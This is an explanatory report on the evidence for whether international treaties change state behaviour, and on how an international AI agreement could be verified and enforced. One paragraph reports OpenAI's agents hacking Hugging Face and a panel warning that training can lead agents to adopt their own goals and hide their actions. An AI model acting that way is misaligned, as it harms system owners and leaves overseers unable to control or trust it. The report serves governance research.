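Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. The IMF doesn't reward countries for accepting or punish them for refusing, so Article VIII is a fairly good test of how a legal promise by itself affects what states do.

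In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year, the raw difference is very large:

- Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations, or 26 per cent.
- Countries that had not accepted it did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 per cent.

The trouble is that

observed gap = effect of the promise + gap that would have existed anyway.

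In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons tried to isolate the promise's effect by controlling for economic conditions and other measurable differences. She still found that the promise made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that some important differences cannot be measured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. The IMF also generally waited until a country had removed most of its restrictions before urging it to sign. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed.

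Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to sign and later behaviour together, letting unmeasured factors influence both. The effect fell to 13 points in a country's first year without restrictions and almost vanished after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries. This can still be useful, because investors can identify serious reformers by a promise that only they are able to make.

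Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may even reform early because it is preparing to sign, and the treaty is then partly responsible for the reform. They also found a technical fault in von Stein's model and traced most of the difference between the results to how each side had handled time. They then matched countries that signed with countries that did not, using past restrictions and signs of a liberal economic policy, and estimated an effect of 24 points in the year after signing.

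Matching cannot remove differences that nobody has measured. Only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories could be matched. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the data are compatible with a small effect or a very large one.

Thirteen years later, *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the case with a model that allows for unmeasured factors but makes less rigid assumptions about them.

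| Analysis | How it deals with selection | Effect on the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons, 2000 | Controls for measured differences | Up to 27 points lower |
| von Stein | Models unmeasured factors | 13 points lower in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Pairs similar countries | 24 points lower in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models unmeasured factors more flexibly | 5.9 points lower on average, lasting about ten years |

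On the last estimate, differences between the countries that signed and those that didn't account for roughly 44 of the 50 points in the raw gap. The effect of signing is small but lasts longer than either side had thought. The model still assumes that the practice of a country's neighbours affects its restrictions only by influencing whether it signs. That may not hold, because a government might copy its neighbours' open policies without signing anything.

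### Evidence from 224 studies

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues studied treaties in general. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Hoffman on the website of Democracy Without Borders, an advocacy group. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

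Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, shipping and security mostly did not. YFile, York University's news site, reports that the UN convention on children's rights had harmful results. Of the four features of treaty design studied, including oversight and transparency, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results in the areas where treaties usually fail. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, stresses this finding in its advice to policymakers.

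This review is the broadest evidence for the enforcement school, but it covers less than 0.1 per cent of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, even if every study in it examined a different one. Governments also choose which treaties to enforce, so enforcement will look more effective than it is if they add penalties mainly to treaties they care about, and less effective if they add them where they expect cheating.

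The project's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, also counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside fines and legal penalties, so the result does not specifically support fines. Some penalties are written into a treaty but have little force in practice. Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* gives the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can recommend collective measures or refer a case to the UN Security Council. Neither possibility was of much concern to Syria's government.

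The review also gives some support to the managerial school. According to Hoffman and colleagues, effective treaties work mainly through socialisation, as governments come to regard the required behaviour as normal, and less through slower legal processes.

### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a hard test because other governments lose little when a country mistreats its own citizens, so they have little reason to retaliate. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, civil liberties, fair trials and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties did not reliably behave better than similar countries that had not, and sometimes behaved worse. Hathaway suggested that ratification can relieve pressure on a government by letting it express good intentions while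 giving up almost nothing.

The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks objected in 2003 that her data measured reported rather than actual abuses. A country that ratifies a treaty may also let in more journalists and monitors, who then report more. Christopher Fariss found in 2014 that monitors had become stricter over the decades, so a country whose conduct improves can keep the same score. When he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the UN torture convention had better records than those that had not, though this does not prove the convention was the cause.

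In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argued that averaging across all countries hides the effect of human rights treaties. A treaty gives local activists a legal argument, puts the issue on the national agenda and sometimes lets victims sue. Stable democracies hardly need this help, while in harsh dictatorships nobody can safely use it. She found the clearest improvements in countries between the two, where citizens had both a reason to organise and some chance of success.

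Selection is a problem here too, and Simmons's statistical remedy requires a factor that affects ratification but does not directly affect human rights, which is hard to find. Yonatan Lupu instead estimated countries' preferences from their wider record of joining treaties, and reported in 2013 that the convention on women's rights had improved practice. He found no significant effect for the torture convention or the covenant on civil and political rights. The harmful effects that Hathaway suspected therefore look doubtful, but the benefits vary widely by treaty and country. Where treaties do help, the pressure comes mostly from a government's own citizens.

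### Why tanker owners obeyed one rule and ignored another

Oil tankers used to wash out their tanks at sea and pump the oily water overboard. From 1954 an international agreement limited these discharges, but ships kept discharging three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments also required many tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixed with oil. The new tanks cost money and reduced the space for cargo, yet almost every owner installed them.

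Ronald Mitchell compared the two rules in *Regime Design Matters* (1994). The comparison is strong because both rules covered the same industry, the same pollution and mostly the same governments, so differences between countries cannot easily explain the result. Inspectors rarely caught a ship discharging oil at night in mid-ocean, but they could check its tanks in any port. Ships also needed a certificate, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked one. According to Downs and colleagues, a day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine for a discharge.

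Managerial scholars treat the case as a success for transparency, while Downs and colleagues attribute the success to the threat of detention. The two explanations depend on each other, because the rules would have achieved little unless inspectors could see a breach and authorities could detain the ship for it. American power also helped, since the United States had threatened to impose its own equipment rules on ships visiting its ports.

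One industry is a narrow basis for a general theory, and ships with the right equipment can still break the rules. In 2016 the cruise company Princess agreed to pay a $40 million penalty in the United States after engineers on one of its ships used a hidden pipe to bypass the pollution controls.

### How far the findings apply to AI

These studies are weak evidence of whether any particular government would keep an AI treaty. The IMF estimates are averages over more than a hundred countries, whereas an AI treaty would depend mostly on the United States, China and a few companies. An average effect of 6 points is not enough to predict what either government would do with a technology it considers vital. Treaties between nuclear rivals are a closer comparison, but there are too few for statistical analysis.

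Some of the managerial school's arguments apply only partly to AI. The United States and China do not lack money or experts, so a serious breach by either would more likely be deliberate. Unclear wording could be a bigger problem for AI than for older technologies, because a definition based on today's models may soon miss the dangerous ones. Chayes and Chayes note that many treaties let members change technical annexes by vote, which is much faster than ratifying an amendment. Patience is harder to recommend for AI. The world could wait eleven years for the United States to finish destroying its chemical weapons because inspectors were watching a stockpile that was only getting smaller.

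The selection problem applies in full to AI agreements, since governments may agree only to tests that their companies already run. One way to check for this is to record, before negotiations start, what governments and developers plan to do, and then compare their later conduct with those plans. A treaty that made them give up something they wanted would be much deeper than most of the treaties in these studies. The 1987 missile treaty is the most hopeful precedent for a treaty without penalties, but missiles are easier to count than copies of a model, and a country that found the other side cheating could rebuild the missiles it had given up.

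## What could an international AI agreement enforce, and how?

No international agreement in force limits how companies train or release frontier models. The first treaty written for AI has one of the five ratifications it needs, the UN's AI bodies can only study and discuss, and the Paris Call of November 2026 is a set of promises. Researchers have proposed much stronger measures, such as inspecting data centres, shutting uncertified countries out of trade, capping training runs or threatening sabotage. All of them need governments to control companies at home, and most would rely on a few countries dominating the chip supply, as they do for now.

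### What exists now

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified. With four more ratifications needed, the earliest the convention could take effect was February 2027. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

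Once in force, the Council of Europe (2024) convention on AI would require its members to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country can choose how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will use its AI Act, so the convention will probably change little for developers there. The convention excludes national defence and does not oblige members to apply it to national security work. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

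The convention would require members to set up national oversight bodies and to report on what they have done, first within two years and then periodically. If a member broke the convention, the others could make recommendations and negotiate. They could also restrict the participation of a country that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations of its founding principles, but the convention sets no penalty for breaking its own rules.

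The UN's two AI bodies have even less power over governments. Neither can demand documents, enter a laboratory or order anyone to stop. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both to non-military AI. A scientific panel of 40 experts reviews existing research and publishes a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and other groups together for up to two days a year.

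The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can still put an independent account of an incident on record. Its first brief examined the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the finding that stopping those agents does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable ones. It also warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. This is useful evidence for a regulator, but OpenAI does not have to respond to it.

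The Global Dialogue may produce something more specific next year. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the chairs of the second meeting, in May 2027, must seek "common understandings" on priorities before a UN review that September. The chairs of the first meeting reported that governments still disagreed about what AI governance should cover and which institutions it needs.

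Several governments also have institutes that test AI models, and ten of these institutes or their equivalents formed a network in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. They run joint tests and compare methods. The network has no power over developers, so each institute depends on its own country's laws or the developer's cooperation for access to a model.

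The Paris Call is the most recent of these arrangements and the only one that companies have signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports six countries and ten companies. In both accounts, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

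In the Paris Call, developers promised to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". This is an advance on paper, because European and Chinese rules largely exempt models that a company does not release. But the declaration does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism or who could order it to. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with sharing news of serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and a signatory that breaks its commitments faces only criticism.

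### The call for independent oversight

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said companies must be accountable, as aircraft and medicine makers are.

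A year is very little time. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and it opened in 1957, but the standard safeguards agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not written until the early 1970s. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). An American representative had earlier objected to the UN's scientific panel, saying that Washington would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reports.

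The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Beijing risks little by taking this position while Washington refuses such oversight and China holds a veto in the Security Council. The direct talks on AI that the two governments have agreed to start may be a better test of each government's position.

On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Only 43 per cent of participating countries supported a text about discussion, so a binding UN treaty looks some way off. The EU has ratified the Council of Europe's convention, so it does not oppose international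 rules as such.

Many poorer countries have different priorities for AI governance. Participants in Barbados, for example, supported keeping frontier models under human control but also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips. An international agreement could offer access to chips in return for accepting its limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol paid developing countries' extra costs of complying.

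### Four designs for stronger enforcement

The main proposals differ in who would notice a breach, who would rule on it and who would make the offender stop.

| Design | Who detects | Who decides | Who compels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | International inspectors | A board of governments | The UN Security Council |
| Certification of countries | National regulators, checked by international auditors | An international AI organisation | Countries that close their markets or withhold chips |
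| Computing limits | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | The treaty's members | Members, through sanctions and ultimately force |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival intelligence agencies | Each rival for itself | Rival hackers, agents or armed forces |

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders at the time, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that they thought the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their use. Restricting use would go well beyond the IAEA's powers. If the new agency could only inspect and report, enforcement would fall to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto it.

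An agency like this would still be useful if governments mostly wanted to comply but did not trust one another. Its reports could reassure each side that the other was following the rules, as the IAEA's reports did in the first years of the Iran deal.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes enforcement through trade restrictions rather than the Security Council. An international organisation would certify countries instead of individual companies or models. To earn a certificate, a country would need adequate rules for its AI industry and a regulator that enforced them. Other countries would pass laws banning imports of products that contain, or were made with, AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The scheme resembles aviation audits and the financial grey list.

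The proposal would let willing countries begin without the others. No government could veto another country's import laws, and the auditors would see fewer company secrets than inspectors who examined each model. But it would be hard to tell which imports contain AI. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains a banned gas, but not whether an uncertified model helped to design it. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its most dangerous project into a military programme.

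Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, have drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for frontier models. People could keep using existing AI that the coalition considered safe.

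The treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. That seems absurdly small beside data centres with 100,000 chips, but the arithmetic explains it. If one H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, 16 of them would reach the upper limit after

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

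or about five years. A cluster small enough to escape registration would therefore be too slow to be of much use for a forbidden run. A hundred such clusters working together could theoretically finish in 18 days. Links between distant sites would slow them down, but inspectors would have to find a hundred small rooms instead of one enormous building.

Better training methods pose a further problem. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued for two years, a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what now takes

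10^24 × 2^(24 ÷ 8) = 8 × 10^24 operations.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. The ban fits their aim, but it is the part of the treaty most open to abuse and the hardest to check, because researchers can come up with ideas without using a data centre. They accept that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement, and that further progress in AI could make it less effective.

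The treaty also covers dangerous projects in countries that refuse to join. Members could respond with sanctions, then with sabotage and, as a last resort, with attacks on the project's hardware. The coalition would need this power because a ban that applied only to members would let other countries gain the advantages of the banned AI. Enforcing the ban this way would also mean threatening war over a danger that the target country might not believe in.

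### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace without any agreement. They expect a government to try to stop a rival from building an AI system that could dominate it. The government would spy on the project, then corrupt the training run or hack the data centre, and bomb the site if nothing else worked. Since each side can expect this, neither should race for control. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

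Ordinary treaty enforcement, which cuts off cooperation, does not deter a government that expects its breach to produce a lasting lead. Destroying the AI project can take that lead away, and it requires no inspectors, votes or trust.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be clear or reliable enough to deter. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that it is much less certain than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but governments may disagree about when an AI project becomes intolerable, and a rival may not see the decisive progress. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in a commentary for the research organisation RAND, worry that the doctrine could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent.

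Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that powerful states would consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to discuss red lines beforehand. They recommend building data centres far from cities and making the steps of escalation clear. That would reduce the risk of misunderstanding but would not make sabotage reliable. The strikes on Iran destroyed enrichment plants but left outsiders unable to locate the uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly destroy the chips while copies of the weights survived elsewhere.

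Sabotage would also make inspection harder, because a government that fears an attack has good reason to hide its data centres, and nobody can monitor them without knowing where they are. It would also be difficult to justify under international law, since a lawful countermeasure cannot involve force, and without a treaty on training there may be no breach to respond to.

### How could anyone check?

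A large training run is hard to hide completely. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, enough for a small city. Satellite images can show its buildings and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where the large data centres are | Usable now |
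| Registers of chip sales | Who holds how many chips | Usable for new chips, but with gaps for old and smuggled ones |
| Visits to data centres | How many chips are there and how they connect | Usable now if the host agrees |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Usable now, but only where people can speak safely |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips or cables | Whether a computation looks like a large training run | Needs development and hostile testing |
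| Security features inside chips | Where a chip is and what work it has done | Partial versions exist, but not ones that rival states could trust |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification, using chips, separate monitoring devices and people. Having several layers is important because a government might defeat any one of them. But much of the technology still has to be built or tested against a determined opponent, so a treaty signed today would have to start with the methods in the upper half of the table.

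The most ambitious methods would check the computation itself. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that chips could occasionally save a compact record of the weights they were working on. The developer would later hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched. They would not have to examine every chip. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips had taken part in a hidden run, the chance that a random sample of n chips would include at least one of them is about

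1 − 0.99^n.

A sample of 300 chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a violation. The calculation assumes that the owner cannot falsify the records or keep the chips used in the violation somewhere else, but a cheating government would try to do both.

Another obstacle is that a device revealing enough to identify a training run might also reveal how the developer trains its models. Engineers are working on devices that would report only whether a run broke the rules, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. China and the United States would each worry about a monitor made by the other. They could build the devices together or each take apart a random sample, but nobody has yet done this for AI on a large scale.

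### One breach under two designs

Suppose that a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and a member country lets a company begin one three times as large on 100,000 H100s. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. The run crosses the limit after

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

and finishes on day 87. Until day 29 nobody has exceeded the limit, so the treaty would need to require companies to declare their plans in advance.

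Suppose the treaty has an inspection agency, and satellite images and chip sales have already drawn attention to the site. The agency asks to visit on day 29, and the host objects. If the treaty copied the Iran deal's 24-day limit for access disputes, inspectors would enter on day 53. They could count the chips at once, but they would need trustworthy records to prove how large the training run was. The methods for producing such records are not ready, so the case could first stall at this point.

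If the inspectors did find proof, the agency's board would still have to rule on it. The fastest of the IAEA's six first referrals to the Security Council took about two months. At that speed, a referral in this case would reach the Council on day 113, nearly four weeks after the run had finished. A board that met within days could avoid this delay, but the Council might still do nothing, because a permanent member that was the host or its protector could veto any action.

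Under certification, the international organisation would ask why the host's own regulator had not stopped the run. If it reacted unusually fast and suspended the country's certificate on day 29, importers could then ban the country's AI products and chip makers could stop deliveries, without a UN vote. But the 100,000 chips already in the building would keep running.

The host now has to weigh its trade against the new model. If it exports $40 billion of AI products a year and countries buying 60 per cent of them enforce the ban, it could lose $24 billion a year. A government that expects the run to bring in $10 billion should give way. One that thinks the model is vital to its security may accept the loss and finish the run, which takes only another 58 days. Certification would probably stall with the importers, who may hesitate to enforce the ban, especially if their own businesses rely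 on the host's models.

Certification looks better suited to a smaller country that depends on trade, since it could take effect quickly and would not be subject to a veto. Neither design would reliably stop the United States or China from completing a training run its government was determined to protect.

### The last step is still a national order

In both versions of this case, the quickest solution would be for the host government to order the company to stop. The US government got Anthropic to switch off two models within hours. An international inspector could not do that without the host's help.

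The other designs also rely on national governments for enforcement. The computing treaty would require each member to ban oversized runs at home. Even a government that gave in to a threat of sabotage would have to make its own companies stop. The Paris Call leaves oversight to "competent national authorities", which is realistic but makes its strength depend on what those authorities can do.

Many national authorities could not enforce an AI treaty under current law. Governments would first have to give them clear powers to halt dangerous models, including models that are never released. These powers would have to apply to cloud companies and data centre owners as well as developers, and let foreign inspectors onto private property.

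Chemical weapons law is a useful precedent. A law Congress passed in 1998 makes it a crime for people and companies in the United States to develop or produce chemical weapons, and lets international inspectors into private plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses. But it also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A similar clause in an AI law could exempt the laboratories that other countries most want to inspect.

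### Chips as leverage, and for how long

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because only a few companies can supply them. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's in Taiwan. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet machines to print the chips' fine patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. South Korean firms supply most of the specialized memory. A handful of governments could therefore require buyers to accept inspections, and could count new chips as they leave the factory.

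Withholding chips works slowly but can hurt a great deal. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips had been doubling about every ten months. Take a country with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power that can no longer buy chips or make its own. If everyone else's stock doubles twice in the next twenty months, its share falls to

20 ÷ (20 + 80 × 4) ≈ 6 per cent.

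It would still have all its old chips, which might be enough for one forbidden run.

Smuggling weakens the effect. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is more than the imagined breach would use. Software that reports a chip's location could help. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed a version, but it is optional, and a country planning to cheat would not install it.

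The governments with this leverage must also want to use it for a treaty, and the most important one, the United States, does not. In June 2026 the State Department's Jacob Helberg told a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains, that governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the administration instead urged partnerships among free-market economies. Nvidia would lose sales under strict limits, and its head wants AI development to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The same supply chain gives other countries little power over the United States, because most of the firms in it depend on American technology, customers or military protection.

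China also has leverage, because it refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which chip-making equipment needs. In October 2025 it announced strict export controls on them, then suspended the controls in November as part of a trade truce. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Chip controls are a poor basis for a long-term safety agreement if governments trade them for other concessions.

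China is also trying to replace the foreign technology. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Producing the machines in large numbers would take longer, so foreign suppliers may keep an advantage into the early 2030s. But China can gain independence without matching the best foreign chips, because it can already make weaker ones with older equipment and use more of them, though this uses more electricity.

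Each ban on chip sales may also weaken the suppliers' future leverage, because it gives the target country another reason to build its own factories. Suppliers could slow that effort by offering chips to countries that accept monitoring, since a reliable foreign supply makes an expensive domestic one less attractive. A country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement, but suppliers could limit that risk by delivering in small batches, each conditional on the latest inspection.
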